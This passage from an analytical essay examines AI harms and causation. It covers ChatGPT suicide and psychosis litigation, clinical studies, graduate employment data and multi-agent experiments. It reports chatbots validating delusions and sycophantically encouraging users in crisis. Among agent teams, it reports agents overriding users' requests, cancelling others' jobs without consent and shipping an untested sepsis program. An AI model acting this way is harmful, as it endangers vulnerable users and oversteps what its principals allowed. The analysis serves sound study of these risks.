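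The claim that the use was unforeseeable looks weak. A month before OpenAI filed that claim, it published an estimate implying that more than a million people a week showed signs of suicidal planning or intent in their conversations with ChatGPT. Foreseeable use can still break the rules, but a company that expects it can design for it.

The argument about earlier illness is more serious, and outsiders cannot yet judge it. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports that OpenAI accused the family of quoting selected excerpts and gave the court the full transcripts under seal. The 100 referrals and the 1,275 mentions come from the same conversations, and neither count shows what effect the rest of the messages had.

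Seven more suits followed in November 2025, according to *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (Tech Justice Law, 2025), whose publisher represents many of the plaintiffs. A February 2026 order brought twelve cases together (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Superior Court of California, 2026) lists Raine among suits from San Francisco, Los Angeles, Alameda and San Diego. The motion for coordination covered eight of the twelve cases, including five over the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48 (The Volokh Conspiracy, *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026).

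Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* reports that the court found common questions of law and fact. Those common questions are a reason to handle the cases together, but they don't establish that the deaths had a common cause. Judges can use the same evidence about how OpenAI built GPT-4o and still reach different conclusions about different users.

The litigation has grown quickly since then. In June, a Canadian mother sued over her daughter's death (The Straits Times, *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide*, 2026). By late July there were about two dozen suits, and lawyers expected at least 50 (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes five more private suits in October, along with suits by the attorneys general of eight states.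 Florida had already sued in June. By early December no jury seems to have decided any of the coordinated cases, and Swift thinks the litigation could last years.

The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI made false claims about safety. They cite the models' sycophancy as evidence that the company manipulated users to keep them engaged. If a state can prove that OpenAI made a false claim, it may not have to prove that ChatGPT caused any particular death, so its task may be easier than the Raine family's.

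Another chatbot company, Character.AI, used a broader defence in a suit over a teenager's death. It argued, as quoted in *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), that the American constitution protects a chatbot's output as speech, and that product liability law does not cover services or ideas. If this defence had succeeded, the case would have ended without a decision on what caused the death. The judge let most of the claims go ahead, according to Bloomberg Government.

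### How many users show signs of a crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the share of users who show signs of distress in a given week. The last column converts these shares to numbers of people, based on 800 million weekly users. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* does the same for the first two shares.

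| Sign in a given week | Share of users | People |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. OpenAI appears to have published no newer shares, though it now reports 1.2 billion weekly users. At the same shares, the first two rows would be 840,000 and 1.8 million users, but the shares may well have changed, since both the models and the users have. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* notes that people with several accounts or devices can inflate the user count.

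OpenAI warns that its detection software produces false alarms, which matter a lot when the signs are this rare. Suppose 400,000 of 800 million users show signs of psychosis or mania, and the software detects 90 per cent of them, or 360,000. If it also wrongly flags one in every 4,000 of the other users, that adds about 200,000 people. The total would be about 560,000, which matches OpenAI's estimate, but more than a third of those people would have been flagged wrongly.

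Even perfect figures on the share of ChatGPT users who are suicidal would not show that ChatGPT harms anybody. The share is far higher among callers to a crisis line, and that is not evidence that crisis lines make people suicidal. People in distress look for somebody to talk to, and a chatbot is free and available at any hour.

The figures do not show whether ChatGPT's users are at greater risk than other people. OpenAI's weekly figure of 0.15 per cent could mean that anywhere from 0.15 per cent of users show signs of suicidal planning over a year, if they are the same people every week, to 7.8 per cent (52 × 0.15), if they are different people each week. In American government surveys, about 1.4 per cent of adults say that they made a suicide plan in the past year, which falls within that range.

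A few dozen published cases also cannot show whether chatbots have raised the rate of psychosis. A large international review published in 2019 put new cases of psychotic disorder at about 27 per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, 800 million people would have about 216,000 new cases a year even if chatbots had no effect. Many of those people would have been using a chatbot in the weeks before they fell ill, and some would have had delusions about it. If chatbots raised the rate by a tenth, they would cause more than 21,000 extra cases a year, but doctors who each saw one or two of them would have no way to notice the increase.

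Detecting an increase would take a comparison group of similar people who used no chatbot, or a different one.

### Clinical records and case reports

The largest American study so far lacks such a group. For *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched notes on mental-health patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, written between December 2022 and April 2026. Among 215,712 patients, they found 73 with a psychotic disorder and a relevant mention of AI. They judged that a chatbot had worsened the psychosis of 28. Another 17 had used AI neutrally, such as to look up recipes, and the other 28 had delusions about AI but no record of chatbot use.

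The 28 are 0.013 per cent of the patients. Bergson and colleagues say this "converges" with OpenAI's estimates, but it is hard to see how, because theirs is a share of patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's estimates for psychosis and mania are 0.07 per cent of users in one week and 0.01 per cent of messages. The true number at Vanderbilt is probably higher, since many doctors never ask about chatbots.

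Seventeen of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with three of the 17 neutral users. The researchers suggest that people may be most susceptible when the illness is new. Another possible explanation is that doctors ask more about a patient's recent life during a first episode.

Even when an episode was the patient's first, the chatbot may not have started it. The researchers classed 18 of the 28 cases as "amplifier", where the chatbot validated distorted ideas the patient already had, and only three as "catalyst", where it brought on symptoms in a previously healthy person. Of the 28 patients, 25 had a history of psychiatric medication.

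Doctors recorded 24 of the 28 cases after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, though only 57 per cent of the study period came after the release. A harmful model could explain this, but so could growth in chatbot use and in doctors' awareness of the problem. Bergson and colleagues say their design cannot establish causation. They cite a similar Danish study in which researchers searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and found 38 whose chatbot use may have harmed them.

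Case reports show how hard it can be to separate the causes of a crisis. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who became manic and delusional after taking drugs. The chatbot appeared to support his delusions and contradict medical advice. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who already had psychosis when he began spending most evenings with a chatbot. His medication had done little for him after six weeks. The chatbot may have kept the delusions going, or he may have withdrawn into using it because he was not getting better.

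Reviews of this literature need careful reading. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* proposes a feedback loop between users' delusions and chatbots' replies, and supports it with a numbered table of cases. However, "Case 21" is an expert commentary and "Case 22" is itself a review, so the number of rows is not the number of patients. *The Parallel Consultation* is more cautious, noting that AI-associated psychosis is not an established diagnosis and that the evidence can suggest mechanisms but cannot show that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

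*Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* points out that delusions have also incorporated the technology of the day for more than a century. Someone who believes that a chatbot is sending him secret messages might once have believed the same of the radio. Unlike the radio, however, a chatbot can answer his questions and tell him that he is right.

### Experiments on models and on people

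Researchers can test a chatbot's replies directly. In 2025, Joshua Au Yeung and colleagues gave eight models 16 scripted conversations in which a user's delusions gradually deepened. Across 1,536 replies, the models offered a safety intervention in only about a third of the places that called for one. Those models are now old, and Bergson and colleagues cite later simulations in which GPT-4o did particularly badly in long conversations, while the newer GPT-5.2 Instant was more likely to challenge a delusion.

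OpenAI's own tests also indicate that much of what a distressed user reads depends on the developer. The company had psychiatrists and psychologists compare more than 1,800 responses to difficult conversations. They found that an updated GPT-5 gave 39 per cent fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o in conversations about severe symptoms such as psychosis, and 52 per cent fewer in conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI has an interest in the result, and its experts agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. Still, the improvement is large, and it came from changing the model while the type of conversation stayed the same.

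OpenAI also estimated that the update cut inadequate responses to suicidal users by 65 per cent in real use, but it did not give the rate before or after, so nobody outside the company can work out how many people still receive such responses.

None of these tests measured how a reply affects the person who reads it, which requires human participants. In a four-week trial in 2025, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text or by voice. Those who used it most were lonelier and more dependent on it by the end. But participants chose how much to use it, and lonely people may have chosen to use it more. Everyone in the trial had ChatGPT, so the researchers could not compare users with non-users.

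There is also good evidence that talking to a chatbot can relieve mental illness. Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders either to use Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, or to wait. After four weeks, depression scores had fallen by an average of 6.1 points on a 27-point scale among the depressed participants who used it, and by 2.6 points among those who waited. Staff supervised the conversations and the trial did not study psychosis, so the result may not apply to someone using a general chatbot alone.

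A chatbot's benefits make its harms harder to detect. Suppose a chatbot prevents 50 suicides in a year and contributes to 50 others. A perfect comparison of users with similar non-users would find no difference in the death rate, even though 50 families would be right that their relative would still be alive without the chatbot.

### Causes that work only in combination

Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) propose in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* that users' vulnerabilities and habits interact with chatbot features such as sycophancy. If so, it may be impossible to say how much of a crisis came from the person and how much from the product.

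Phenylketonuria is a standard example of such an interaction in genetics. People with the condition have inherited two faulty copies of a gene and cannot properly break down phenylalanine, a substance found in most foods that contain protein. On an ordinary diet, phenylalanine builds up in a baby's body and damages the brain. Babies who start a special diet soon after birth usually develop normally.

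Suppose 100 babies with the condition eat an ordinary diet and all suffer brain damage. Either normal genes or the special diet would have prevented every case. The gene therefore accounts for 100 per cent of the cases, and so does the diet. The total is 200 per cent because each percentage is the share of cases that removing one cause would prevent, and every case needed both causes.

Phenylketonuria looks purely genetic where everyone eats ordinary food, just as lung cancer did in Rose's country where everyone smoked. It would look like a disease of diet if everyone had the gene and only some people ate ordinary food.

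The pattern is probably less clear with chatbots, because people also have crises without them. In an invented example, 100,000 of a chatbot's million users are vulnerable in some way.

| Crises in a year | With a cautious model | With an over-agreeable model |
|---|---|---|
| 900,000 other users | 9 | 9 |
| 100,000 vulnerable users | 20 | 100 |
| Total | 29 | 109 |

Replacing the over-agreeable model would prevent 80 of the 109 crises, or 73 per cent. If the vulnerable users had only the same risk as everyone else, they would have one crisis instead of 100, so their vulnerability accounts for 99 of the 109, or 91 per cent. The two shares add up to 164 per cent because 80 crises needed both the vulnerability and the model. Another 19 needed only the vulnerability, and 10 would have happened anyway. (This assumes that the over-agreeable model protects nobody.)

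All 100 crises among the vulnerable users happened to people who were already ill, but the chatbot's design caused 80 of them. A company therefore can't rule out its design as the cause of a user's crisis just by proving that he was already ill. It would have to show that he was one of the 20 users who would have had a crisis even with a cautious model.

A user's earlier mental illness can even strengthen a claim. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* covers a suit by a man who had bipolar disorder before he shared his delusions with the chatbot. Tech Justice Law (2026) describes Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide, as having no history of mental-health issues. His family's lawyers stress this because it removes the most obvious other explanation for his death. But in the invented figures, the over-agreeable model harms only vulnerable users, so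 the man with a diagnosis would have better evidence of how it harmed him. That would not defeat the family's claim, because someone can be vulnerable without a diagnosis, and the complaint alleges that ChatGPT is unsafe for developing minds in general.

OpenAI moves sensitive conversations to safer models, much as doctors test newborns for phenylketonuria and change the diet only of those who have it. The blood test finds nearly every affected baby, but software that looks for signs of crisis will miss people who hide their distress or whose delusions sound plausible. Only improving the model that everyone uses would help those people.

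### Whether a product can cause a harm and whether it did

Lawyers distinguish *general causation*, whether a product can cause a type of harm, from *specific causation*, whether it caused a particular claimant's harm. Smoking can cause lung cancer, but that alone does not prove that it caused a particular smoker's cancer. In cases about drugs and chemicals, claimants usually have to prove both. Some courts accept evidence of a doubled risk, which is evidence of general causation, as enough to prove specific causation too. Nobody has measured that relative risk for chatbots, so neither side can yet use this rule.

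OpenAI could probably supply the best evidence on general causation. Companies often release a new model to some users before others. If OpenAI chose those users at random and compared how many in each group later showed signs of a crisis, it would have something close to a clinical trial of one model against another. It would need to look for those signs outside the conversations, such as in medical records that users agreed to share. Otherwise, a warmer model might seem more harmful only because people confided in it more.

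Specific causation may be easier to investigate for a chatbot than for a drug, because the conversation leaves a dated record. Courts do not require epidemiological evidence to decide whether one person's urging caused another's suicide. In 2017 a Massachusetts judge convicted Michelle Carter of involuntary manslaughter over her messages and calls to her boyfriend, based only on evidence about the two of them. A jury could reason about a chatbot's messages in the same way.

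An investigator can give the recorded conversation to another model and see whether its next reply is safer, but cannot test how the user would have responded to that reply. To judge whether a different reply would have changed what the user did, the investigator has to draw inferences from what he wrote afterwards, how he had coped with earlier crises and who else was helping him. Excerpts that either side has selected are a poor basis for those inferences.

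Under California law, a defendant's conduct generally counts as a cause of harm if it was a substantial factor, meaning more than a remote or trivial one, even if it was not the only cause. The Raines therefore do not have to prove that their son was well before he used ChatGPT, but they cannot win by showing that some replies were bad if those replies made no difference to what happened.

One set of conversations can also raise two questions of specific causation. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025, after ChatGPT had apparently agreed with his delusions about her. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) describes a state suit over whether ChatGPT contributed to her death and a federal suit, brought for his estate, over whether it contributed to his. The judge refused OpenAI's request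 to halt the federal case because the judge doubted that the state case would resolve everything in it. Both juries could accept that Soelberg was seriously ill and that ChatGPT was too agreeable, and still reach different verdicts.

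## Harm without a faulty system: job loss and competing agents

Irene Chang finished a degree in industrial and systems engineering at Georgia Tech in May 2026. She had been applying for entry-level data analyst jobs since September 2025. By August 2026, she estimated that about 450 applications had led to 19 interviews and no offers, according to NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026).

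Suppose some of those employers need fewer junior analysts because an AI model now does routine analysis cheaply and well. The model works as its developer intended, and the employers have an ordinary reason to use it. Chang's problem, unlike the lawyers' invented citations, would then not come from an error that somebody could correct. Among AI harms, her case is the closest to that of Mills's unemployed man. As with him, whether it is a public issue depends on whether enough other people are in the same position for the same reason.

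### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence comes from ADP, which runs payroll for over 26 million workers at American firms. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, sorted occupations into five groups by how much of their work a language model could do or assist with. They compared how employment in each group had changed since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

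In the August 2026 version of their paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2026) track 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms, up to June 2026. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6 per cent, and employment in the most exposed group of occupations still rose by about 4 per cent. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed groups was 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three (1 − 0.89/1.10). Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

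Earlier versions of the paper reported 13 per cent and then 16 per cent. Comparing those figures with the 19 per cent makes the decline look faster than it was, because they adjusted for whatever else was happening at each firm and the 19 per cent does not. On the newer measure, the gap was already 15 per cent in July 2025.

The 19 per cent gap mostly reflects a shift in which occupations young people work in, and is not the share who lost work. Of every 100 workers aged 22 to 25 in November 2022, about 57 were in the more exposed occupations and 43 in the others. By June 2026 the numbers were about 51 and 47, so the total had fallen by only two. Young workers still did worse than older workers, since employment grew in every older age group.

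Firms mostly made this change by hiring fewer young people. Young people also left their jobs less often, and the drop was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. This makes the harm hard to see, because no one is told they lost their job to AI.

The most specific evidence that AI is a cause comes from how people use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data on conversations with Anthropic's Claude to separate uses that replace a worker's effort from uses that assist it. Young people's employment fell in occupations where replacement was common, but not in those where assistance was. The researchers suggest that AI more easily replaces textbook knowledge than knowledge gained on the job, which new graduates lack. They call their results descriptive and do not claim to have measured AI's effect.

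### Interest rates, remote work and other shared causes

In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) blame interest rates. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI, but their argument rests on dates that anyone can check. Advertised vacancies in the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, just as the Federal Reserve began to raise rates and more than six months before ChatGPT was released. They also doubt that large companies could have reorganised their work around ChatGPT within months, since the business version came out only in August 2023.

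They explain the age pattern with a hypothetical occupation that has the same number of workers at every age from 22 to 65. It stops hiring for a year but lays nobody off. A year later it has no 22-year-olds, so the group aged 22 to 25 has shrunk by a quarter. The older groups are the same size because younger colleagues have aged into them. A hiring freeze that treats everyone alike can therefore appear to target young workers.

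This explains well why a freeze would hurt young workers most, but not why exposed occupations froze harder than others. Iscenko and Curto Millet think those occupations are more sensitive to interest rates. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, reply that the available measure suggests they are less sensitive. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to interest rates but has little exposure to AI. When they allowed for interest rates in the August version, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations went from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points.

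That test is weaker than it looks. The measure comes from data before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss how the 2022 rate rises affected office jobs. The gap kept widening after rates had stabilised and begun to fall, which is better evidence that interest rates don't explain it.

Once Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for changes in each firm's total employment, the decline became significant only in 2024, and they accepted that other factors probably caused at least part of the earlier fall. AI is a more plausible cause of a decline that began in 2024 than of one that began in early 2023, but the later start also means that AI explains less of the total decline. The researchers' later estimates of this kind were sensitive to how they prepared the data.

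Fortune (2026) reports that other critics blame remote work or over-hiring by technology companies during the pandemic. The Harvard economist David Deming, quoted in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), thinks remote work is the more likely cause because junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT was released. Allowing for remote work reduces the payroll gap only to 15.2 points, and leaving out technology firms also hardly changes it. Exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the others during the pandemic, by mid-2020, but have since lost about 30, so a return to normal explains less than half of the fall.

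The gap shrank most when the researchers controlled for the share of graduates in each occupation. It halved to about 9 points and was only weakly significant. Something other than AI may have hurt graduates, such as the schooling they missed in the pandemic. Or AI may be best at the kind of work graduates do, in which case controlling for education removes part of AI's own effect. The payroll data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

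ADP's clients may also not be typical. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 13.2 points in the payroll data but only 2.2 points in a large national survey, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, and most of the difference is in education, health and public administration. Some young people may have taken jobs at firms outside the payroll sample.

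### Studies of unemployment

Graduate unemployment was 5.6 per cent in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford. We would expect such a rise if AI were shutting graduates out of work altogether, but the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment also rose among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI.

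Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, studied unemployment in June, July and August 2026, reasoning that the newest graduates would suffer first. Unemployment among these graduates was no higher than in earlier summers, and it had not risen significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Official figures leave out people who want a job but have stopped looking, so Fairlie and Wu added them. This raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

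Evidence from elsewhere is mixed too. ProMarket describes a study of Swedish job advertisements that used the seven months between Sweden's first interest rate rise and ChatGPT's launch to separate their effects, and found little evidence that ChatGPT had one. In France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues reported in *Generative AI* in October 2026 that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, but that total employment did not differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

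These results conflict less than they seem to, because a graduate who wanted to be an analyst and became a site supervisor adds to the payroll gap but not to unemployment. It seems likely that fewer young people in the United States are entering occupations exposed to AI, and that AI is part of the reason, though nobody has a reliable figure for how large a part. There is little evidence so far that AI has left large numbers of them without any job.

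### What the group figure leaves open about one graduate

Even if AI had caused the whole 19 per cent gap, that would not establish why Chang has no offer. Suppose 100 graduates want jobs as analysts, and 90 of them would find one in ordinary times. With 19 per cent fewer places, 73 find one, and the number without a job rises from 10 to 27. About 63 per cent of those 27 are excess cases. But if only 60 would have found a job in ordinary times, the number without one rises from 40 to 51, and the excess share is about 22 per cent. The same percentage loss of jobs is therefore much weaker evidence about why any one person has no offer in a field that was always hard to enter.

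Chang may or may not be among the excess cases. Her rate of about one interview for every 24 applications would be informative only if compared with the rate for similar graduates who applied to similar employers in, say, 2019. She may also interview badly, live in a city with few suitable jobs, or keep applying to employers that use the same screening software. She can work on some of those problems regardless of how AI has affected the number of jobs.

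Changing fields is also a better remedy for her than it was in Mills's slump, when 15 million of 50 million were out of work, because occupations less exposed to AI have been taking on more people her age. But she would be leaving the field she trained in for four years, a loss the employment figures don't measure.

Each employer can save money by hiring experienced people from other firms instead of training juniors, but if they all do that, there will eventually be fewer experienced people to hire. No single employer can prevent this by continuing to train juniors, because its trainees can leave.

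### Nine agents and two services

Economists cannot observe how the years since 2022 would have gone without ChatGPT, but researchers who study groups of AI agents can make a similar comparison by giving the same model the same task under different arrangements.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) provides the simplest example. Nine agents each had to send a job to one of two services. Service A could complete six jobs and service B two, but the agents did not know this and could not see one another's choices. They all received the same report that A had just completed a job.

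If every agent acts on that report and chooses A, six jobs get done and B goes unused. If each agent instead chose A with a probability of 81 per cent, independently of the others, the group would complete 7.29 jobs on average. The best possible result is eight jobs, which requires agents with the same information to act differently. If only one agent switched to B, it would certainly get its job done, but it has no way to know how many others will switch. Replacing one agent with a better one would hardly help, and telling them all to choose B would make the result worse.

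### One agent for everyone or one each

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested more realistic versions of this problem, with up to five models and 77 scenarios in which several people share something limited. In some runs, a single agent, the coordinator, served everyone. In others, each person had a separate agent, and the agents could usually message one another. The figures below are for Claude Opus 5.

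| What people share | Measure of success | One coordinator | Separate agents that can communicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| An overnight computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| A queue for adding changes to software before a deadline | Value of changes added, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| A fully booked clinic | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% |

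In a fourth setting, groups ordered food or booked trips together, and one person had a particular request, such as eating early because of medication. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

The reasons differed by setting. With the computing budget, someone had to decide which jobs mattered most, and fewer agents did anything in larger groups. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. Teams also used tokens on jobs that never finished. In the software queue, the coordinator almost always put the more valuable of two changes first, while the separate agents did so less than half the time.

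At the clinic, the agents often had the information they needed but did not act on it. Opus 5 tended to give an urgent patient a later appointment rather than move somebody's routine one. In the scenarios where facts about a patient arrived over several calls, the agent handling the case had all the facts for 57 per cent of the patients it failed. Opus 5 teams at the clinic did better with only the shared calendar and patient notes than when they could also send direct messages.

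In the group orders, the request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but often the agent had not yet read the message. The final order met the request 56 to 68 per cent of the time when the agent had read it, depending on the model, and 19 to 36 per cent of the time when it had not.

This is the two-way substitution test with the setting changed and the model kept the same, and the setting clearly matters. But some agents were also at fault. In more than half of the Claude teams' group orders, an agent made an unsupported claim about somebody, and most teams' agents overrode the request at some point. With the computing budget, GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without consent several times per run. The ordering system is also badly designed, because it lets an agent pay before it has read its messages. The software queue is a clearer case of harm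 without a fault, because each agent did its own user's work and nobody was responsible for the order of the queue.

The coordinator also knew from the start what everyone wanted, which may not be possible in real life. People competing for a clinic appointment might not agree to share an agent, and strangers often have no way to arrange it.

Different remedies worked in different settings. For the computing budget, adding a lead agent with instructions to rank jobs by value made teams of four and eight better than the coordinator. For group orders, letting only a lead agent check out made little difference. When rerun, Opus 5 orders that had failed honoured the request 45.5 per cent of the time with no changes, 47.4 per cent with a lead, and 73.1 per cent when the software blocked payment until the agent had read its messages. At the clinic, firmer instructions about booking urgent patients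 the same day raised Opus 5's success from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, above the coordinator's.

### When agents share a goal and nobody checks

Conflicting interests explain some of those failures, but agents working for the same client can also fail as a group. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same job either to one agent or to a team made up of a project manager and eight programmers. All the agents ran on the same Claude model.

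One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The client wanted the program to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. The researchers had made it impossible to meet both targets. In a test group of 100 patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 of them. Treating only those 27 at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 at $500 each costs an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost.

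Teams of agents made worse choices for patients than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's, missing about 16 more patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. More capable models were not consistently safer or worse in teams. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models.

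Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to *diffusion of responsibility*, a psychological term for people's tendency to do less in an emergency when others are present. Each programmer was assigned one part of the program. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to discover that it would miss patients, and to fix it when they did. Across all five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more of the cases than teams did. After the researchers allowed for whether anyone had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to 4 points and was no longer significant.

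The evidence is weaker for the news task, where these behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one model. In addition, another Claude model judged what each agent had done by reading the transcripts, and it could have made mistakes.

The changes to the team provide better evidence, because the researchers made them deliberately. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the instructions stressed safety, and a group chat helped only some models. Putting one programmer in charge of the whole program's safety, with permission to change anyone's code, raised the share of cases caught on the sepsis task by 26 percentage points. A written safety specification from the manager raised it by 15 points alone, and the two together raised it by 32. The specification did not lead to more testing, so it seems to have worked differently, by making each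 programmer more cautious.

An agent that keeps to its own part of a job is usually doing what its developer wants. In the July 2026 security test, agents caused harm by going beyond their task. Training agents to step in whenever something looks wrong could make such incidents more common, which is a reason to explicitly give one agent the wider responsibility.

### Structural risk, accidents and misuse

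Discussions of AI risk used to divide it into misuse, where somebody uses a system to do harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in a way nobody intended. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that this division leaves out structure, the conditions under which people and organisations make choices. They wanted analysts to ask, for example, whether a technology creates new trade-offs between private gain and public harm, or makes a competition look as if the winner will take everything. In their example, AI can destabilise nuclear deterrence without a malicious user or a malfunction.

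If AI has reduced the number of jobs for new analysts, that harm belongs here too, as does the software queue. The sepsis program is a mixed case. Missing so many patients looks like an accident, but the cause was how the researchers had divided up the work.

Mixed cases like this prompt the objection that the category is too broad. Almost every accident has structural causes, such as pressure from a deadline or a competitor, so nearly everything could count as structural. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* concedes that the category has vague boundaries if it is defined as risks in which structural causes are especially important. Knowing that nuclear instability, graduate hiring and a muddled food order are all structural also doesn't help a regulator decide what to do about any of them.

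Calling a harm "structural" may also excuse people too easily. In a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah says the word suggests to him that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. By contrast, he observes, people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing.

The best reply is to consider structure for every harm, alongside misuse and malfunction, rather than as a separate category of harm. This means asking which condition somebody could change so that the same people or agents would do less harm. For group orders, the answer was to block payment until the agent had read its messages, and for the sepsis program it was to put one agent in charge of safety. Both changes are precise enough to put in a rule. Asking about structure does not excuse anyone, because somebody designed the ordering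 system, and, as the philosopher Iris Marion Young argued, people can share responsibility for a structural injustice without being to blame for it.

The objection is stronger for graduate jobs. Interest rates, remote work, education and AI are all structural explanations, so everyone in that dispute already agrees that the problem is a public issue. They disagree about which condition to change. If interest rates caused the gap, a central bank can narrow it by cutting them, but if AI caused it, cheaper borrowing might only help firms buy more AI.

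## How complaints become public issues, and who is then responsible

Governments and payroll companies count jobs, so economists can argue about why graduates are out of work. Nobody keeps a comparable count of the people a screening program wrongly rejected or a chatbot misled. Before anyone looks for a shared cause, some of those people have to notice that something went wrong, suspect it was not their fault, and find one another.

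### Naming, blaming and claiming

Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980), in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, divided this process into three steps. *Naming* means recognising that an experience has been harmful. Shipyard workers who installed asbestos insulation used to take breathing trouble for granted after ten years in the job. Asbestosis became a basis for compensation only when they began to see their condition as a problem. *Blaming* means holding somebody else at fault and believing that something could be done. *Claiming* means taking the complaint to that person or organisation and asking for a remedy. If they refuse or stall, there is a dispute.

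Most injuries never lead to a public complaint. A worker may never learn that he is ill, or he may complain only to his wife. People who blame themselves are also less likely to see what happened as an injury or to complain about it. Job applicants are prone to blame themselves because employers seldom give reasons for a rejection, and it is easy to believe that a weak résumé was the cause.

The losses at each step multiply. Suppose a fault harms 1,000 people, a fifth of them realise it, a quarter of those blame the system, and a tenth of those complain, leaving five complaints. If these go to five different companies that use the same software, each company receives only one and has no reason to suspect a pattern.

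People can also rename an old experience. Felstiner and colleagues describe a Chicago television programme in which a woman spoke about being strip-searched by police over a routine traffic citation and winning damages. Hundreds of women then telephoned the station with similar stories. Her lawsuit had turned a grievance about police practice into one woman's case, and the broadcast made it collective again. Hammerslev's *The dynamic and iterative pre-dispute phases* draws on 572 articles that apply or cite the three-step framework, and describes the process as iterative, whereas the original framework was linear.

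### The Post Office Horizon scandal

In 1999, the British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Self-employed sub-postmasters ran most of the branches, and the Post Office told them that their contracts made them liable for any shortfall. Horizon sometimes showed money missing when none was. Many sub-postmasters made up the difference from their savings. Between 1999 and 2015, the Post Office prosecuted about 700 sub-postmasters.

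Jo Hamilton, who ran a village post office in Hampshire, watched a shortfall of about £2,000 double on her screen while she followed the helpline's instructions. She later pleaded guilty to false accounting so that the Post Office would drop a charge of theft.

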